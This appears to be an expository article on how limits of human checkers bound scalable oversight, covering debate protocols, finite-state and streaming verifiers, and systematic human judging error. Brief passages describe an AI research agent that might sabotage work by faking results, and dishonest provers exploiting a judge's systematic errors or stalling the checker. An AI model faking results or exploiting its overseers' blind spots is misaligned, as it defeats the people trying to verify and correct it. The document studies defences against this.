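# How limits on human checkers' memory and error rates bound scalable oversight

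## How a limited person can check a stronger system

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving an AI system correct feedback on work that its human supervisors cannot efficiently judge. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for people who cannot tell by reading it whether it will run. The usual remedies give the person AI help, such as a second AI that looks for flaws or two AIs that argue opposite sides. A person still has to reach a verdict, and people can keep only a little in mind at once and sometimes judge wrongly. How much such a person can verify is partly a mathematical question. Since the 1980s, researchers in complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they require, have studied weak but honest computers that question strong but untrustworthy ones.

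### Work that a machine can check

On some tasks the person hardly has to judge anything. The extreme case is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof in November 2026 with the company's model Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, instead of a paper in English (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). One independently written checking program accepted the complete proof after 27 minutes and 42 seconds (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

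The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives four grounds for certifying the result. Certification relied on human judgment mainly for the first, that the formal statement expresses Riemann's conjecture. Experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted that statement, which is a few lines long. For the rest, programs compiled the code, confirmed that the theorem it proves matches the vetted statement, and checked the steps of the proof.

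Most tasks people give AI have no such statement to check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) calls a task "crisp" if it has clear criteria for success and "fuzzy" if it does not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph shows a bus. The paper counts deciding what a set of experiments implies about an AI system's safety among the hard ones. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the example of drafting a contract, where a single misplaced comma can cost millions. Every passage has to be right in the judgment of competent human readers, but having experts read every line of every draft costs too much. Some steps must still rest on human judgment, and the aim is to need as few of them as possible.

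### Provers, checkers and coins

In the theory, a powerful but untrusted prover argues that a claim is true, and a limited but trusted checker (or verifier) decides whether to accept it. In a debate, a second powerful party, the refuter, argues that the claim is false, and the checker is called the judge.

A good procedure gives two guarantees. Completeness means that the checker accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover defends it honestly. Soundness means that the checker rejects a false claim with high probability whatever the prover says. Without a refuter, soundness depends on the checker alone. In a debate, completeness must hold against any refuter as long as the prover follows the rules, and soundness must hold against any prover as long as the refuter follows them.

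A protocol can reach the right verdict with high probability even if a single run is often wrong. One protocol from Brown-Cohen and colleagues accepts true claims with probability at least 3/5 and false ones with probability at most 2/5. If the judge runs it 101 times and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong verdict drops to about 2 percent. This calculation assumes that errors in different runs are independent, which is doubtful for human judges.

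Checkers also toss coins, because a prover who can foresee every question can prepare for it. Suppose a prover claims that two wines differ, but the checker cannot taste any difference. The checker tosses a coin out of the prover's sight, pours the wine it selects, and asks which wine it is. A prover who is bluffing passes ten rounds with probability 1 in 1,024. This test needs private coins, and it is worthless if the prover can watch the toss (public coins). Shafi Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that a checker with a reasonable amount of time can always replace a private-coin test with some public-coin test, but a checker with almost no memory cannot always do so.

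### Memory, and five kinds of problem

Memory here means the number of different internal states a checker can be in. A checker with S bits of memory has 2^S states, so 10 bits give 1,024. The question and the transcript of what the other parties have said do not count toward this memory, because the checker can read them but cannot write on them. Models differ on whether the checker may reread them. Similarly, a lawyer with a contract on the desk does not have to memorize it, but she does have to remember her place and whatever she is working out. If the question counted, every checker would need at least enough memory to hold it, and nobody could study weaker checkers.

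A checker also needs memory to keep its place in a text. Pointing to one line among 17 million takes 25 bits, and each doubling of the text adds one more. Memory that grows this slowly is called logarithmic. A finite-state checker has a fixed number of states however long the input is, so it cannot record its position in a long enough text.

A computation runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Exponential time allows the number of steps to double, or more, with each added symbol. The table lists the problem classes that recur in work on weak checkers.

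| Class | What it takes to decide the answer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regular languages | A fixed number of states | Is the number of ballots in this pile even? |
| NL | Logarithmic memory, plus guesses that are always lucky | Does a route lead from one junction to another on a map of one-way streets? |
| P | Polynomial time | What does the last cell of a spreadsheet show, if each cell depends on earlier ones? |
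| PSPACE | Polynomial memory, with no limit on time | Can the first player force a win at Go within a set number of moves? |
| EXPTIME | Exponential time | Can White force a win at chess on a board of any size, with no limit on the number of moves? |

Each class contains the ones above it. The lucky guesses in NL are like those of a traveller who always guesses the next turn correctly and so has to remember only the current junction. A helpful prover could supply these guesses. Another class, NP, lies between P and PSPACE and contains the problems whose solutions may be hard to find but are easy to check, such as making a school timetable without clashes.

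### A person as a black box

Brown-Cohen and colleagues bring people into this theory by treating human judgment as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer in one step. In their example, a researcher asks an AI to review the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn, and the plan is to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. "Does this study contain a clear flaw?" is then a question for the oracle. Because people disagree, the oracle may answer at random. If three in four raters would see a flaw, it answers yes with probability 3/4, independently each time.

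In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a polynomial-time checker can verify any problem in PSPACE by questioning a single prover, with no refuter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that this theorem becomes false once the computation may consult an arbitrary oracle, which is the role the model gives to human judgment. Shamir's method turns logic into arithmetic, so that "A and B" becomes the product of two numbers. The checker then evaluates the resulting formula at random numbers, which almost always exposes a false claim. With a human rater as the oracle, the checker would need answers to questions that don't exist. A question to a person is encoded as a string of zeros and ones, so there is no question whose first digit is 5 and whose second is 7 for the rater to answer.

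Debate between two competing provers doesn't require expressing the verifier's computation as arithmetic, which a lone prover relies on. This gives debate an advantage when a person makes the final judgment, because the theory has to treat that person as a black box. A lone prover then loses power, and adding a second prover to refute the first restores it.

### Why one line of argument is enough

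*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the basic debate game, a zero-sum contest between two AI agents. Both agents answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent said the most useful true things.

To find out which problems this game can decide, Irving and colleagues modeled the human judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and placed no limit on the debaters' ability. Such a judge can solve problems in P without help, and problems in NP if one agent presents a solution to check. Each further reply extends this range, up to PSPACE. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal play, over a polynomial number of statements, produces the right answer. The proof is short because every problem in PSPACE already has the form of a game between a prover and a refuter.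 The question is whether there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a next move, and so on, after which some easily checked condition holds. The prover makes the "there is" moves and the refuter makes the "for every" moves.

A game in which each player makes one statement shows why the judge doesn't need to see the rest of the game. Each entry in the game's table is the verdict the judge would reach after hearing one pair of statements.

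| | Refuter replies c | Refuter replies d |
|---|---|---|
| Prover opens with a | Prover wins | Refuter wins |
| Prover opens with b | Prover wins | Prover wins |

The claim is true because opening b beats both replies. A strong prover plays b, the refuter replies, and the judge looks at one of the four entries, never needing the row for a. If the claim were false, each opening would have a winning reply, and a strong refuter would find it. The judge can therefore learn about the whole tree from a single path, but only if both players are good. With 20 statements and two options at each turn, the tree has 1,048,576 endings, and the judge still reads only 20 statements and judges one ending.

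Irving and colleagues also apply the idea to counting primes. In a small version, the prover claims there are 32 primes below 128, when there are 31. The refuter objects, and the prover must say how many lie in each half of the range. The true counts are 18 and 13, but the prover's must add up to 32, so at least one is wrong, say 14 for the upper half. The refuter points to that half and the prover splits it again. Seven halvings leave a single number, perhaps 91, which the prover has to call prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and rejects the claim. The judge has done a few additions and tested one number out of a possible 128. For numbers up to 60 binary digits, the range would hold more than a billion billion numbers, and the dispute would take 60 halvings.

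Irving and colleagues call these results analogies, because no trainable system will play perfectly on every problem in PSPACE. Their hope for real debates depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which they treat as an empirical claim. The theorem also assumes that the judge never gets the last step wrong.

### Slips and systematic errors

Suppose the judge in the prime-counting debate mistakes 91 for a prime, as people easily do. A prover who knows this can overstate the count by one and include 91 as the extra prime. The refuter can only challenge the count at 91, so the judge accepts a false total despite being right about the other 127 numbers. Here the refuter could correct the judge by pointing out that 91 is 7 times 13, but the error would stand on any question where no further statement changes the judge's mind. Because the debaters choose which question the judge has to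 decide, a low average error rate is less reassuring than it seems.

Repeating a judgment reduces random, independent errors but not systematic ones, which recur on the same question across attempts and across people. A judge who makes random, independent errors on one question in ten can reduce the error rate to 2.8 percent by answering each question three times and taking the majority, and to below 1 percent by answering five times. Someone who thinks that 91 is prime will still think so at the fifth attempt, and a panel of people with the same belief will vote for it unanimously.

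The random oracle is a good model of occasional slips. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, explains that a procedure has to sample enough answers to overcome noise, but has to ask different questions to get around a systematic error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open whether their results extend to an oracle that is simply wrong on some questions, and protocols for that case came later. Such errors are not unusual. UK AISI's research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory* describes the known biases of human judges as highly correlated over time and from one judge to another. Training an AI on human approval can make the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the mistakes that remain after such training are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. This can happen even if the AI does not intend to deceive anyone.

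### The assumption of good human input

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, show how much a safety case would depend on the human judge in practice. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the research, for instance by faking results. The company trains the agent through debate and keeps training it during use. The argument has four steps: the agent has learned to play the debate game well, good play implies mostly correct answers, the error rate stays low during use, and the setting can tolerate the remaining errors. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can make this argument convincingly yet.

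The second step needs a standard of correctness, but research questions have no answer key. The sketch's standard is an ideal procedure, far too large to run, that lays out every argument and counterargument and uses a human judgment at the end of each path. Debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following one path. Even if it does, the answers are only as good as the human judgments, so Buhl and colleagues list "good human input" among their key assumptions. This means that human judgments must reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions people actually face in the debates.

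In most training runs, a model that predicts human verdicts would stand in for the human judges, so errors can come from the judges themselves or from the model mispredicting their verdicts. In the online version of the sketch, UK AISI expects random errors to average out over training and worries only about systematic ones. It counts good human input among the hardest parts of the case. Trial debates could supply evidence, and in mathematics researchers can compare the judges' verdicts with known answers, but an error rate measured there may not apply to fields without known answers. Buhl and colleagues leave open how low the rate of systematic error would have to be.

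## A checker with almost no memory and one prover

A finite-state checker cannot tell by itself whether a long string is a palindrome (a string that reads the same backwards as forwards), even if it can reread the string any number of times in either direction. It would have to compare the first symbol with the last, the second with the second-last and so on, and it has too little memory to keep track of its position. *Finite state verifiers I* (Dwork and Stockmeyer, 1992) studies what such a checker can verify by questioning a prover.

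Condon's *The Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proof Systems* describes a simple protocol for proving that a string is a palindrome. The prover recites the string from beginning to end several times. Before each recitation, the checker secretly tosses a coin. On heads it compares the recitation with the text from left to right, and on tails from right to left. An honest recitation of a palindrome passes either way. If the string is not a palindrome, such as abb, no recitation can match it in both directions, and the prover does not know which direction the checker is using. Each recitation therefore exposes the false claim with probability at least 1/2, and the chance that the claim survives 20 recitations is less than one in a million. The checker only has to remember which direction it is reading and how many recitations it has heard.

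### Why the coins have to stay hidden

A prover who could see the coin toss would recite the string in whichever direction the checker was about to read. Dwork and Stockmeyer proved that, with public coins, no protocol lets a finite-state checker verify palindromes, even in unlimited time.

Their proof assumes that a public-coin protocol exists and then shows how to cheat it. The inputs are palindromes that consist of a string w followed by w reversed. When the checker's reading head crosses the midpoint, the checker carries across only its state, and it has a fixed number of states. The effect of w on the checker can therefore be described by a list of probabilities. For each pair of states, the list gives the probability that the checker leaves w in the second state if it enters in the first. The list has the same number of entries however long w is. The number of noticeably different lists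 grows only polynomially with the length of w, whereas the number of strings doubles with each added symbol. So, once the strings are long enough, two of the same length, u and v, must have almost the same list.

The prover now presents u followed by v reversed, which is not a palindrome. While the checker reads the left half, the prover answers as if the input were u followed by u reversed, and while the checker reads the right half, as if the input were v followed by v reversed. The checker accepts almost as often as it would accept a real palindrome. For this to work, the prover must always know which half the checker is reading, and it can work that out only by seeing the checker's coin flips.

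A checker with logarithmic memory can also verify much more if it hides its coin flips from the prover. According to Condon, with no limit on time, such a checker can verify exactly the problems in P if its coins are public, and everything in EXPTIME if they are private.

### What unlimited time makes possible

With hidden coins and unlimited time, Dwork and Stockmeyer's finite-state checker can verify the answer to any problem that a computer can solve in 2^(cn) steps, where n is the length of the input and c is some constant. One such problem, whether White can force a win at chess on a board of any size, roughly illustrates the method. The prover chooses White's moves, and the checker tosses coins to choose Black's moves and announces them. If White has a forced win, the prover wins every game. If not, Black's random moves will occasionally form a successful defence, and the prover must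 then lose the game or falsify the record of it. A refuter would choose that defence deliberately, but random moves may produce it only once in a doubly exponential number of games.

The checker must also notice if the prover falsifies the record. In the general protocol, the prover writes out a computation step by step, and each symbol depends only on a few neighbouring symbols in the step before. The checker secretly picks a symbol and has to find the same place in the next step, about n symbols later. Its memory holds only a few symbols, so it cannot count to n and instead uses the input to measure the distance. It moves its reading head one place along the input for each symbol the prover sends, and when the head reaches the end, the symbol it is waiting for has arrived.

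The drawback is that the expected number of steps may be doubly exponential in the length of the input. Even with every constant set to 1, an input of ten symbols would take 2^1,024 steps, a number with 309 digits.

### Being kept busy forever

A checker that cannot count cannot tell how long it has been working, so a prover may try to stall it instead of deceiving it. We must therefore distinguish weak error, which includes only false acceptance, from strong error, which also includes cases where the prover keeps the checker busy forever on a false claim.

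The difference is large for finite-state checkers. Condon and Lipton showed in *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs* (2005, first presented in 1989) that a finite-state checker can verify every recursively enumerable problem if only weak error matters. These are the problems for which some program eventually confirms every true claim, though it may run forever on false ones. One of them is whether a given program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide in general.

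In their protocol, the prover repeatedly recites the program's run, writing each number in the program's memory as a row of marks. The checker has to make sure that a number in one step agrees with the number in the next, but it cannot count the marks. Instead it tosses coins, a method that goes back to the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds. It tosses two coins for each mark in the first number and, separately, two for each mark in the second. It also goes through both numbers together twice, tossing one coin per mark each time. If both numbers are 13, each of these four sets has 26 coins, so the separate sets are as likely to come up all heads as the joint ones. If the numbers are 3 and 13, one of the separate sets has only six coins and has a one in 64 chance of coming up all heads. The joint sets have 16 coins each, and the chance that either comes up all heads is at most one in 32,768.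 Over a great many recitations, the separate sets will come up all heads hundreds of times as often as the joint ones, and the checker rejects. A difference of one mark would hardly affect the coin results, so the checker also compares the two numbers' remainders after division by a fixed number such as 10, which takes only a few states.

A prover can falsely claim that a program stops without lying about any step, by truthfully reciting the run forever while the checker waits for it to end. A guarantee that allows this would be of little use to a supervisor who had to act on the verdict. Dimitrijevs and Yakaryılmaz (2018), in *Probabilistic verification of all languages*, extended the result to every problem, but only by giving the checker a coin whose chance of heads encodes all the answers in its digits. If strong error must also be small, Condon and Lipton proved that a finite-state checker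 can verify only problems that some algorithm can decide.

### The secret spot check

The palindrome protocol hides which of two comparisons the checker is making. The same idea works for much harder problems. Suppose that the input should have the form w#w: a text, a separator and a second copy of the text, like a contract and its duplicate. A machine with two reading heads could check this easily by placing one head at the start of each copy and moving both forward in step. A finite-state checker has only one head. Say and Yakaryılmaz (2014), in *Finite State Verifiers with Constant Randomness*, have the prover report what all the heads of such a machine would see, while the checker secretly follows one of them. For w#w, one round goes as follows:

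1. The checker tosses a hidden coin to choose a copy, and moves its head to the start of that copy.
2. The prover reports the two symbols in first place, one from each copy, then the two in second place, and so on until both copies end.
3. The checker rejects if the two reported symbols differ, or if the symbol reported for its own copy is not the one under its head.
4. If it reaches the end without finding anything wrong, it accepts.

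Here is how a dishonest prover might deal with the input 0110#0111, whose copies differ in the last place.

| Place | First copy | Second copy | Prover's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 and 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 |

If the prover truthfully reports the fourth place as 0 and 1, the checker rejects at once. Reporting 0 and 0 is a lie about the second copy, and reporting 1 and 1 is a lie about the first. The prover therefore has to lie about at least one copy, and with probability at least 1/2 the checker is following that copy. Seven rounds with fresh tosses reduce the chance that the false claim survives to 1 in 128, or 0.8 percent. Seven tosses are enough for a text of any length.

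Say and Yakaryılmaz apply this to machines with any fixed number of heads. With four heads, a single lie can go unnoticed in up to three out of four rounds, so bringing the error below 1 percent takes 17 rounds. With eight heads, it takes 35 rounds.

Extra heads can serve as memory. A head's position on a text of n symbols is a number up to n, so a few heads can store a few such numbers, which is as much as a machine with logarithmic memory can store. The prover supplies the correct guesses that NL allows. A finite-state checker with a constant number of private coins can therefore verify every problem in NL. Say and Yakaryılmaz proved that it cannot verify any problem outside NL. As long as the number of coins stays fixed, even logarithmic memory and a two-way conversation with the prover would not let it verify more.

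Stalling is again the weak point. In many of these machines, one head waits until another reaches a particular symbol. If the checker happens to be following the waiting head, it relies on the prover to report the other head's arrival, and a dishonest prover can say "not yet" forever. This cannot happen in the check of w#w, because the checker moves to its starting place before it listens to the prover. For NL in general, Say and Yakaryılmaz have the checker reject a certain share of all claims outright, so that the prover can stall it at most half the time, but this means the checker also rejects some correct proofs. With two heads, it accepts a correct proof with probability 3/4 and rejects a false claim with probability at least 5/8. With eight heads, the figures are 9/16 and 65/128, which is barely better than chance. Their method cannot improve these figures by repetition, because each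 new round gives the prover another chance to stall.

### From a few hidden coins to all of P

Gezer and Say (2025), in *P has polynomial-time finite-state verifiers*, count the checker's hidden and visible coins separately. They first show that a constant number of visible coins does not help a finite-state checker, which can still verify only the regular languages, the problems it could solve alone. In the spot check, for example, a prover who knows which copy the checker is following can lie about the other one. The general proof relies on a fixed number of coins having only a fixed number of outcomes. A machine with no coins could therefore let the prover name a set of outcomes that all lead to acceptance and have a total probability above 1/2, then let an opponent choose which of them to test. Earlier work had shown that a finite-state machine of this kind recognizes only regular languages.

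Public coins become useful when the checker also has a few private ones. Gezer and Say prove that a finite-state checker with a constant number of private coins and polynomially many public ones can verify every problem in P in polynomial expected time. The prover can still make the checker run forever, but the designer can make the probability of this as small as desired.

The proof starts from a checker with more memory. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2008) constructs proofs for every problem in P in which the checker uses public coins, logarithmic memory and polynomial time. Condon had already shown that public coins and logarithmic memory suffice for P, but her checker needs exponential expected time because the right moves have to come up by chance in its coin flips, as in the chess games.

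Goldwasser and colleagues save that time with algebra. They arrange the computation in layers, with the input at the bottom and the answer at the top, so that each value comes from two values in the layer below. Each layer has a polynomial, a formula made of sums and products, which gives the layer's values at certain points and is also defined at other points. The prover's claim about the answer is a claim about the top polynomial at one point. Through a short exchange with the prover, the checker reduces this claim to one about the next polynomial down, at a point that depends on the checker's coin tosses. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at very few points, so a false claim about one layer almost always leads to a false claim about the layer below. At the bottom, the checker computes the polynomial's value from the input without the prover's help. Logarithmic memory is enough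 because the checker can forget each claim once it has moved on to the next.

Gezer and Say turn this checker into a finite-state one in two steps. They first replace its memory with several reading heads. They then apply the secret spot check, in which the prover reports what all the heads read and the new checker, which has a single head, secretly follows one of them. The coins in the proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues were already public, so the new checker can let the prover see those coin tosses.

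To limit stalling, the checker spends most rounds using its own head as a clock instead of following any head. It sends its head on random walks along the input, which take a long but polynomial time on average. If the clock runs out before the round is over, the checker rejects. The prover cannot tell a clock round from a spot-check round, so stalling nearly always fails.

This makes lies harder to catch, so the checker needs more rounds and more private coins. Suppose the simulation needs eight heads, and the checker uses ten private coins per round, so that it follows each head with probability 1/1,024. The prover can then stall it forever in a given round with probability at most 7/1,024, or 0.7 percent. But a lie about one head may also go unnoticed in 1,023 rounds out of 1,024, and the underlying proof may accept a false claim half the time even if the prover reports every head truthfully.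 Gezer and Say's formula therefore guarantees only that each round exposes a false claim with probability 1/2,048. Pushing the chance of false acceptance below 1 percent takes about 9,430 rounds, or some 94,000 private coins. That number is constant in the sense that it does not grow with the input.

Of these results, only the verification of all of P depends on Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs. The proofs about NL and the regular languages don't need them, and neither does Gezer and Say's proof that their checker can verify nothing outside P. For problems that many processors working in parallel can solve very quickly, an older construction by Fortnow and Lund can replace Goldwasser and colleagues' proofs. The dependence matters for human checkers because the algebra in those proofs, like Shamir's, breaks down at any step that rests on human judgment, while the spot check only compares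 symbols.

Nobody knows whether the small chance of endless looping is necessary. Dwork and Stockmeyer showed that finite-state checkers with private coins can verify some of the hardest problems in NP even when they must always halt and run in polynomial expected time. Whether these checkers can verify all of P is still open.

### Reading a long record once

All these checkers can reread the input as often as they need. But a person watching an AI agent's log scroll past may see each line only once, and may learn only afterwards which line matters. *Annotations in Data Streams* (Chakrabarti, Cormode and colleagues, 2012) studies a checker in this position, which reads a long stream of data once, in order. A prover who sees the same stream may add notes to it.

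The basic example is a lookup. The checker reads N bits and is then asked for the bit at a given position. On its own, it needs memory proportional to N, because it could be asked about any of the bits. If a prover helps, the checker can instead divide the stream into blocks and keep a short fingerprint of each. The prover then repeats the whole block that contains the requested bit. The checker computes this block's fingerprint and, if it matches the stored one, reads off the answer.

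A fingerprint is a single number computed from a block of bits. To fingerprint the block 1011, which has ones in places 1, 3 and 4, the checker secretly picks a random number r, say 10, and multiplies r − 1, r − 3 and r − 4. This gives 9 × 7 × 6 = 378, and the checker keeps only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. With 17 as the prime, the remainder is 4. If the prover later claims that the block was 1001, the checker computes 9 × 6 = 54, which leaves a remainder of 3, and rejects the claim. Of the 17 possible values of r, only 1 and 4 would have let this false claim pass. A larger prime lowers the chance of such an error. For blocks of 1,000 bits and a prime near a million, a false block passes with a chance of at most about one in a thousand. The checker can compute the fingerprint as the bits arrive, with at most one multiplication per bit.

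A million bits can be split into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 bits. The checker then stores 1,000 fingerprints and the prover sends 1,000 bits of help. With 100 fingerprints, the blocks and the help grow to 10,000 bits, and with ten fingerprints, to 100,000. The number of fingerprints times the bits of help is always a million, and Chakrabarti and colleagues proved that, apart from constant factors, no protocol of this kind can achieve a smaller product.

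The proof replaces the prover with extra memory. Suppose a protocol needs h bits of help and v bits of memory. The checker can run about h copies of it side by side, with separate random choices, using about h times v bits of memory. At the end, it tries every possible h-bit message in place of the prover's and sees whether a majority of the copies accept any of them. With this many copies, a majority is very unlikely to accept a false answer on any message. The checker has now solved the lookup problem alone, which requires memory of order N, so h times v must be of order N too.

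For many tasks, the help and memory required depend on when the checker learns what to look for. A lookup is trivial if the position is known before the data arrive. Similarly, if the prover announces the median (the middle value of a list) in advance, the checker only has to count the larger and smaller items, which takes logarithmic memory. If the prover cannot name the median until the stream ends, the product of help and memory must again be of order N. Advance notice is not always enough. Computing the exact sum of the squares of how often each item occurs requires a product at least of the order of the number of possible items, even if the prover knows the whole stream beforehand. *Annotations for Sparse Data Streams* (2013) contains a problem for which help and memory cannot be traded off smoothly.

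### Replacing memory with conversation

These limits apply when the checker never answers the prover. *Verifying Computations with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (Cormode, Thaler and Yi, 2011) lets the two exchange messages after the stream has ended. For lookups, sums of squares and several other tasks, this reduces both memory and communication to a number of words proportional to the logarithm of the number of possible items. Each word holds one number, which takes a logarithmic number of bits, so the memory in bits is polylogarithmic, meaning it grows like a fixed power of the logarithm.

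For example, suppose four users visit a website 2, 3, 1 and 4 times, and the prover claims that the squares of these counts add up to 30. The checker labels the users 00, 01, 10 and 11, using two binary digits, x and y. The formula f(x, y) = 2 − x + y + 2xy gives the right count for each label, and it can also be evaluated at other numbers. Before the stream begins, the checker secretly picks one number for each digit, say 5 and 7. It only needs to learn f(5, 7) from the stream, and it can do this without knowing the formula. Each visit by user 00 adds (1 − 5)(1 − 7) = 24 to a running total. A visit by 01 adds (1 − 5) × 7 = −28, one by 10 adds 5 × (1 − 7) = −30, and one by 11 adds 5 × 7 = 35. After all ten visits, in any order, the total is 74, which equals f(5, 7).

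The conversation then goes through the digits one at a time:

1. The prover sends the formula 13 + 2x + 2x². It should give the sum of the squares for the users whose first digit is x. The checker puts in 0 and 1, gets 13 and 17, and confirms that they add up to 30.
2. The checker reveals its first secret number, 5. The formula gives 73 there, and this is now the total that the prover has to justify.
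3. The prover sends 9 − 66y + 121y², which should equal the square of f(5, y). At 0 and 1 it gives 9 and 64, which add up to 73.
4. The checker puts its other secret number, 7, into this formula and gets 5,476. That is the square of 74, the number it has stored, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims 31. The first formula has to be false, because the true one adds up to 30. The prover might send 13 + 3x + 2x², which gives 13 + 18 = 31. When the checker reveals the 5, this formula gives 78 where the true one gives 73, so the prover now has a second false total to defend. The prover can escape only if a false formula agrees with the true one at the checker's secret number. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, and the prover must choose each formula before learning the number. With secret numbers as small as 5 and 7, a guess might succeed. In practice the checker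 picks them from a huge range and, as with fingerprints, keeps only remainders after division by a large prime.

Labeling a million possible items takes 20 binary digits, so the protocol takes 20 rounds. The prover sends three numbers per round, 60 in all, and the checker stores its 20 secret numbers, the running total and a few intermediate results. Without conversation, the same task would need about 1,000 numbers of help and 1,000 of memory. If the stream has a million entries and the prime is a little over a trillion, the checker accepts a false total with a probability of at most about one in 25 billion. Later protocols need only a constant number of rounds, with logarithmic memory and communication, according to *Streaming Verification in Data Analysis* (2015). The method also works for much more than sums of squares. In the proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues, the checker needs the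 input only to evaluate the bottom polynomial, and *Practical Verified Computation with Streaming Interactive Proofs* (2011) notes that it can collect what it needs in a single pass.

Using so little memory requires the checker to do a lot of arithmetic. In the example, each visit took one multiplication, but with 20 digits each entry in the stream takes about 20 multiplications of 12- or 13-digit numbers. A million entries therefore require about 20 million multiplications while the stream is passing, and a single slip would make the checker reject an honest prover. A computer can do this easily, but a person would have to leave it to a trusted program, and could do so only if the record and the question about it can be put into numbers.

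## A debate judge with almost no memory

A finite-state checker with one prover and a constant number of hidden coins can verify only the problems in NL. If a refuter also takes part, the same kind of checker can verify every problem in P. The refuter can pick out the false part of a claim, so the checker has to follow only that part.

A small spreadsheet shows how this works. Each cell contains either a typed value or a formula that combines two earlier cells.

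| Cell | Content |
|---|---|
| A | TRUE |
| B | FALSE |
| C | TRUE |
| D | A OR B |
| E | B OR C |
| F | D AND E |

The prover claims that F is TRUE. This requires both D and E to be TRUE, so the refuter chooses which to dispute, say E. E needs only one of B and C to be TRUE, so the prover chooses C. The judge looks at C, sees TRUE and accepts. If C were FALSE, the refuter would again dispute E, and the prover would have no good choice left. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) applies this game to logical circuits of any size, with a judge that can look up any point of the transcript.

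Every problem in P can be written as a spreadsheet of this kind. The judge only has to remember which cell the players have reached, which takes only logarithmic memory. A lone prover would have to justify both inputs of every AND, and the checker would have to keep track of every cell not yet justified.

### A judge that only listens

Demirci, Say and Yakaryılmaz (2014), in *The Complexity of Debate Checking*, study a judge that sends no messages to the players. The prover and the refuter take turns writing symbols, and the judge reads the resulting debate once, in order. It may reread the input any number of times, but not the debate. If it tosses coins, neither player sees the results.

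The refuter always sees what the prover writes. In some versions, the refuter can also write messages that only the judge can read. Demirci and colleagues compare this to a debate with a deaf prover, who learns what the refuter says only if the refuter writes it on a board. The table lists the problems the judge can decide.

| Judge's memory | Judge's coins | Refuter hides nothing | Refuter hides some messages | Refuter hides all messages |
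|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | Regular languages | E | NSPACE(n) |
| Fixed | Constant number | P | EXPTIME | PSPACE |
| Logarithmic | None | P | EXPTIME | PSPACE |
| Logarithmic | Constant number | P | EXPTIME | PSPACE |
| Logarithmic, in polynomial time | Logarithmic number | PSPACE | PSPACE | – |

E contains the problems that a computer can solve in 2^(cn) steps, where n is the length of the input and c is a constant. NSPACE(n) contains those it can solve with lucky guesses and memory proportional to n. The dash marks a case that Demirci and colleagues do not classify.

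The second and third rows are the same, so a few hidden coins help this judge as much as logarithmic memory does. The coins can replace the memory because of the secret spot check. The positions of several reading heads store the address of the current cell, and the judge secretly follows one of these heads.

The fourth row shows that coins add nothing for a judge that already has logarithmic memory. A judge that tosses three coins acts as one of eight judges without coins, all of which read the same debate. A judge with logarithmic memory can run all eight side by side and go with the majority, so it doesn't need to toss coins.

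Hiding the coins from the players seems to matter in the last row too. Condon showed that if both players can see the coins, a judge with logarithmic memory can decide at most the problems in NP, even when the refuter hides nothing. With hidden coins, the judge reaches PSPACE, which most researchers believe is much larger than NP. *Debates with small transparent quantum verifiers* (Yakaryılmaz, Say and Demirci, 2014) also gives NP as the limit for a judge with fixed memory and visible coins. If that judge must never make a mistake, it can decide only the regular languages.

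### Why it helps to hide messages from the prover

A hidden message from the refuter can replace a hidden coin and catch lies more often. In the spot check for w#w, a text followed by its copy, a judge without coins can let the refuter choose which copy to follow, in a message hidden from the prover. If the copies differ, the prover has to lie about one of them, and a refuter who knows which one it is will choose that copy. The judge then catches the lie every time, whereas a coin flip would select that copy only half the time. If the prover could see the refuter's choice, it would lie about the other copy.

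Demirci and colleagues use the same idea to check long computations. The prover repeatedly recites every step of the computation. When a step doesn't follow from the previous one, the refuter secretly marks where the error appears in the second step and the corresponding place in the first, and the judge compares the few symbols around the two marks. The refuter marks in secret because a prover who saw the first mark would recite the next step correctly, making the refuter look like the liar.

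The refuter may also be dishonest and mark two places that don't correspond, so that a correct recitation looks wrong. The judge has too little memory to count the symbols before each mark, so it tosses coins for every symbol, much as Condon and Lipton's checker does to compare two numbers. With about 60 coins per symbol, the judge is at least 512 times as likely to accept the claim as to reject it when the marks are misplaced. If the marks correctly show an error, it is at least 256 times as likely to reject the claim as to accept it. Usually the coins lead to neither, and the recitation continues.

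This protocol works for every problem in PSPACE. If the refuter can also send public messages, the players can debate a game such as chess on a board of any size. The refuter openly chooses Black's moves and secretly marks errors in the prover's record of the game. The prover has to see Black's moves to answer them, so hiding only some of the refuter's messages gives the judge more power than hiding all of them.

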